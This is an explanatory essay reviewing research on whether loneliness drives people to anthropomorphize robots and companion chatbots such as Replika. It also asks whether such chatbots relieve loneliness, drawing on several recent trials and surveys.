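A robot's appearance may also matter. Powers et al. (2014), in *Social connection modulates perceptions of animacy*, suggested that people with an unmet need for connection may require less evidence that a face is alive. If so, loneliness should matter most in borderline cases and little with a robot that is obviously a machine. *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (2023) measured people's loneliness, showed them robots on video, and found that the link between loneliness and anthropomorphism depended on the robot's appearance. That supports the general idea, but it also gives researchers many ways to explain a failure to find the effect, unless they say in advance which robots should produce it.

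Interest in robots could hide a real effect of loneliness. Suppose that loneliness makes people want company but also makes them less interested in meeting anything new, and that both the wish and the interest increase anthropomorphism. If each step has a standardized coefficient, the total effect of loneliness is the sum of the two paths:

$$(0.4 \times 0.3) + (-0.4 \times 0.3) = 0$$

The numbers are invented, but they show how a researcher could find no overall effect even when sociality motivation works as the theory predicts. If the second path were slightly stronger, lonely people would anthropomorphize less, as Dang and Liu's theory implies.

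The small-sample explanation needs the fewest extra assumptions, and the cancellation idea is the easiest to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to a loneliness treatment and to either a real robot or a video of it, then check that the treatment made them lonely. They could also measure interest in robots and ask people how much they want company, a desire that predicted anthropomorphism among chatbot users in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025).

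## What the research implies for companion chatbots

A companion chatbot answers questions, asks its own and may remember what its user said yesterday, while the alarm clock Clocky can only roll away and squeal. Conversation brings to mind what people know about humans, which the three-factor theory calls elicited agent knowledge, and it does so for every user, lonely or not. This seems to imply that loneliness should matter less to whether people see a mind in a chatbot than in a clock, though this is an inference from the theory rather than a finding.

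Chicago Booth describes an isolated British woman with severe social anxiety who fell in love with her sound system, which she called Jake. A stereo does little to suggest a mind, so if the theory is right, she must have seen one in it mainly because she wanted company. People need much less motivation to see a mind in a chatbot. *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter by Gray, Yam and colleagues, including Waytz, reports that ELIZA, a 1966 program that mostly turned people's statements back into questions, convinced many users that they were talking to a human. The Uehiro Oxford Institute cites a study in which 67 percent of participants attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT.

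The theory could also support the opposite prediction. If a motive has more effect on how people see things that already act somewhat like humans, lonely users might differ more from other users in how much mind they see in a chatbot than in a clock. Ratings of a chatbot should also bunch less at the bottom of the scale than the gadget ratings did in the 2024 registered report, which would leave more room for a difference to show. The theory doesn't specify how its three factors combine, so deciding between the predictions requires data.

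### What Epley and Waytz have said about attachment to machines

In their pre-2017 interview about the film *Her*, Nesterak asked Epley whether interacting with an AI could ever be as real and meaningful as interacting with a person. "Not in my lifetime," Epley said, but he almost immediately took it back, saying that such predictions usually turn out wrong. He thought it might be possible with a system that took in millions of human utterances and learned to respond as people do, which is roughly how developers now build chatbots. He also worried that somebody might design a phone that was "the social equivalent of heroin," artificially triggering feelings of connection.

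Such systems existed by August 2026. In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Epley told Fortune that a conversation with a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person, and so creates no meaningful connection, "because, in the end, there's nothing there."

In the 2025 handbook chapter, Gray, Waytz and their colleagues write that "people can even fall in love with machines." Their example is Geoff Gallagher, an Australian who bought a $6,000 robot named Emma for company after his mother died and came to think of her as his wife. They also argue that if communicating with people through machines weakens social skills such as empathy, dealing with machines instead of people should affect those skills more. They finished the chapter just after ChatGPT came out and left ChatGPT for later reviewers to cover, so these remarks are about machines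 in general, not companion chatbots.

### Do lonelier users see more mind?

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton tested this in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). They recruited 183 adults online and randomly assigned them to spend at least ten minutes a day, for 21 days, either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Of the 155 who finished, 78 had used Replika.

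Before learning their task, participants answered 20 questions about loneliness and three about their desire to connect. On days 7, 14 and 21 they rated the chatbot or the games on 22 items, such as whether it could feel pain and whether it was conscious of them.

Desire to connect predicted how much people anthropomorphized Replika (*ρ* = 0.40), but loneliness at the start did not (*ρ* = 0.03). Here *ρ* is the correlation between people's ranks on the two measures instead of their raw scores, which suits lopsided data like these.

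With 78 people, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the correlations run from roughly −0.19 to 0.25 for loneliness and from 0.20 to 0.57 for desire to connect. The study therefore makes a strong link with loneliness unlikely, but it can't rule out a weak one, such as the correlation of 0.22 that Gao and colleagues found among Chinese adults. The evidence that the two correlations differ is more convincing, because chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty, even if they had come from two separate groups of 78.

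Some people also anthropomorphized the word games, perhaps as opponents, but desire to connect hardly predicted it (*ρ* = 0.07). If the Replika result came only from people who give high ratings to everything, a similar correlation should have appeared for the word games. A wish for company may affect how people see a thing only when the thing can answer. But the difference between 0.40 and 0.07 is only just larger than chance would usually produce, so the comparison needs repeating.

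Guingrich and Graziano suggest that loneliness scales don't measure the motivation to engage with others, and that earlier experiments meant to induce loneliness may have induced a desire to connect instead. This fits the McGill finding that attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. It would also preserve sociality motivation as an explanation for anthropomorphism, but loneliness could no longer be used to measure it. However, they misreport the 2008 work when they write that people who expected to end up alone attributed more mind to AI agents. That experiment measured supernatural belief.

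People's existing attitudes toward AI may matter more than their desire to connect. In an exploratory analysis, Guingrich and Graziano tried to predict anthropomorphism of Replika from 29 traits, using a method that shrinks weak predictors toward zero. Desire to connect stayed in the model with a coefficient of 0.03, while positive personal attitudes toward AI had one of 0.25. The scales differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but someone who wants company and dislikes AI may well anthropomorphize Replika very little.

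### The mediation result

Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants whether the chatbot had helped or harmed their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. They scored the size of the effect, ignoring its direction, and then tested a chain in which desire to connect leads to anthropomorphism and anthropomorphism leads to a larger social impact. A mediation analysis multiplies the two steps to get the indirect effect and adds whatever link remains:

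$$\underbrace{0.54 \times 0.30}_{\text{through anthropomorphism}} + \underbrace{0.13}_{\text{remaining link}} \approx 0.29$$

The first number is the expected rise in anthropomorphism for each one-point rise in desire to connect. The second is the expected rise in social impact for each one-point rise in anthropomorphism, among people with the same desire to connect. Anthropomorphism accounts for a little over half of the total link between desire to connect and social impact.

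The statistical results would look the same if the causal story were wrong. The experimenters randomly assigned people to Replika or word games, but they did not randomly assign anyone to want company or to see a mind in the chatbot, so both steps are correlations. Participants also rated the chatbot's mind and its social impact in the same surveys. Someone whose chats helped them get on with their sister might think better of the chatbot and so rate its mind more highly, which would reverse the second step. Enthusiasm for AI could also raise both ratings.

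Word-game players who saw more of a mind in a crossword also reported that it had affected their social lives more. The link, which is the second step, was 0.31, practically the same as with Replika. It is hard to believe that a relationship with the crossword was responsible, so some of the link probably reflects how people answer questionnaires. On a separate 18-question scale of social health, people who anthropomorphized Replika more scored no differently from the rest.

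### Do disconnected people turn to chatbots?

People in the Princeton study had not chosen to use Replika, so their answers can't show who seeks out a chatbot. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed people who decided for themselves whether to use one. More than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered four surveys over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 26 to 30 percent at any one time reported using chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

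The psychologists asked people a single question about how emotionally isolated they felt, and used a broader, more stable measure of social connection. On both measures, people who felt more cut off tended to use chatbots more four months later. Increased chatbot use also predicted greater emotional isolation at the next survey, but it did not significantly predict lower social connection.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is closer to a settled view of oneself, which a few months of chatting would hardly change. That is reasonable, but the isolation result could also be a fluke, since a single question is a noisier measure than a long scale and the analyses were exploratory. The finding that disconnected people turn to chatbots is better supported because it appeared on both measures.

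Even that finding is observational. Knowing which came first rules out only some explanations. For example, a slow decline in someone's health might first lead them to a chatbot and later leave them isolated. After break-ups, Epley's own example of a time when people need somebody, social connection tended to fall, but chatbot use did not rise.

App reviews also suggest that lonely people seek out chatbots sold as company. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, trained a language model to detect mentions of loneliness and found them in 19.5 percent of Replika's reviews and 0.4 percent of ChatGPT's. However, some reviewers may mention loneliness because they saw it in an app's marketing.

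Neither study asked whether lonelier users saw more of a mind in the chatbot.

### Does it relieve loneliness?

Talking to a companion chatbot seems to reduce loneliness for a few minutes. De Freitas and colleagues had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing, and rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. Loneliness fell by about 7 points with either the chatbot or a person. It fell by 3 with YouTube, which was not statistically significant, and rose by 5 among those who did nothing. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the procedure, but the results held when they put those people back in.

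They then had 314 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported their loneliness each day. Chatbot users' loneliness was about 6 points lower on average after each session than before, and they were also less lonely after sessions than the comparison group. But the chatbot users had just finished a pleasant conversation, while the comparison group was reporting at an ordinary moment in the day.

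If the benefit lasted, chatbot users should still be less lonely when they start their next session. Their loneliness before sessions averaged 36.6 over the week, while the comparison group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days 2, 3 and 5. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups. The relief from chatting seems to have worn off by the next day, and the later journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the reductions as "momentary."

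Ruo-Ning Li, Dunn and others looked for a longer-lasting effect in a two-week trial, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a fellow student every day, to text a supportive chatbot named Sam, or to write one sentence a day in a journal. Students who texted a peer became less lonely. Those who texted Sam ended up as lonely as those who kept the journal, although their negative moods lifted right after texting.

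Sam's messages contained more empathy than the human peers' did, so a lack of empathy from Sam can't explain the result. The students, however, expressed far less empathy toward Sam than toward a peer, and the researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it. The prospect of friendship may also explain the result, since the students had met their peers briefly in person before texting and could meet them again. A third of the pairs exchanged contact details at the end. The trial shows that a potential friend is better than a chatbot, which is less surprising than if the peers had stayed anonymous. Most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with.

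Longer use may even increase loneliness. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a random half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. This group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than people who carried on as usual. Osmonbekov reports that they also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family, even though they enjoyed the conversations.

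The Princeton study found no such effect on loneliness after 21 days, but it had only 155 participants, compared with 12,365 in the French trial. For a difference between two groups to be statistically significant, it would have to be about 0.32 standard deviations in the Princeton study but only about 0.035 in the French trial. The Princeton study could easily have missed a small harm, and the harm in the French trial could be real but too small for most users to notice. Both trials also assigned people to chat whether or not they wanted to, so neither is good evidence about very lonely people with nobody else to talk to.

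Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace better food. This extends Epley's comparison of loneliness with hunger, and it suggests how the findings of the short and long studies could both be right. A chatbot might ease loneliness for a while but leave a person less inclined to seek company. The French result on meals and time with friends fits that account. The Princeton study fits it less well, because Replika users reported more desire to connect than the word-game players on days 7 and 14, though not on day 21.

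### A reminder that it isn't alive

In 2017, the World Economic Forum described experiments that addressed, more directly than most chatbot research has, whether the comfort people get from humanlike products depends on seeing a mind in them. The researchers made people feel excluded, for instance with an online game of catch in which the other players stopped throwing them the ball. Excluded people tend to make up for it in small ways, such as exaggerating how many Facebook friends they have. They did not do so if they had first interacted with a humanlike product, such as a Roomba vacuum cleaner that seems to smile. When the researchers reminded them that the product wasn't alive, the effect disappeared.

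On that evidence, the Roomba comforted people only if they saw it as something like a companion, or at least didn't think about the fact that it wasn't one. However, exaggerating how many friends one has is only an indirect sign of an unmet need, and a vacuum cleaner offers little besides the appearance of company. A chatbot can also give advice, distraction and a reason to put a bad day into words, all of which might still help people after they are reminded that it isn't a companion.

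De Freitas and colleagues came close to testing this. They compared a caring chatbot called Jessie with a formal AI assistant built on the same language model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant. People rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100 with Jessie and 25 with the assistant, and this statistically accounted for much of the difference in how far loneliness fell. One item used to measure feeling heard was "The chatbot put itself in my shoes," and agreeing with that is close to attributing a mind to the chatbot.

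But the two chatbots differed in more than warmth. Each of the assistant's messages carried a label stating that an AI system had generated it. While waiting for a reply, the assistant's users saw a notice that it was processing their request, whereas Jessie's users saw "Jessie is writing." The assistant's users therefore got something like the Roomba reminder with every message, so the experiment can't separate the effect of kindness from the effect of the label. Testing a caring chatbot with the label and a formal one without it would separate them.

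Jessie's users knew they were talking to an AI, because the researchers had told them at the start, but they still felt less lonely. People can know something without having it in mind, as with Epley's chocolate cockroach. This might reconcile these results with Epley's remark that "there's nothing there", because people can feel heard by a chatbot for a quarter of an hour without dwelling on what it is, and still feel the next day that nobody knows them.
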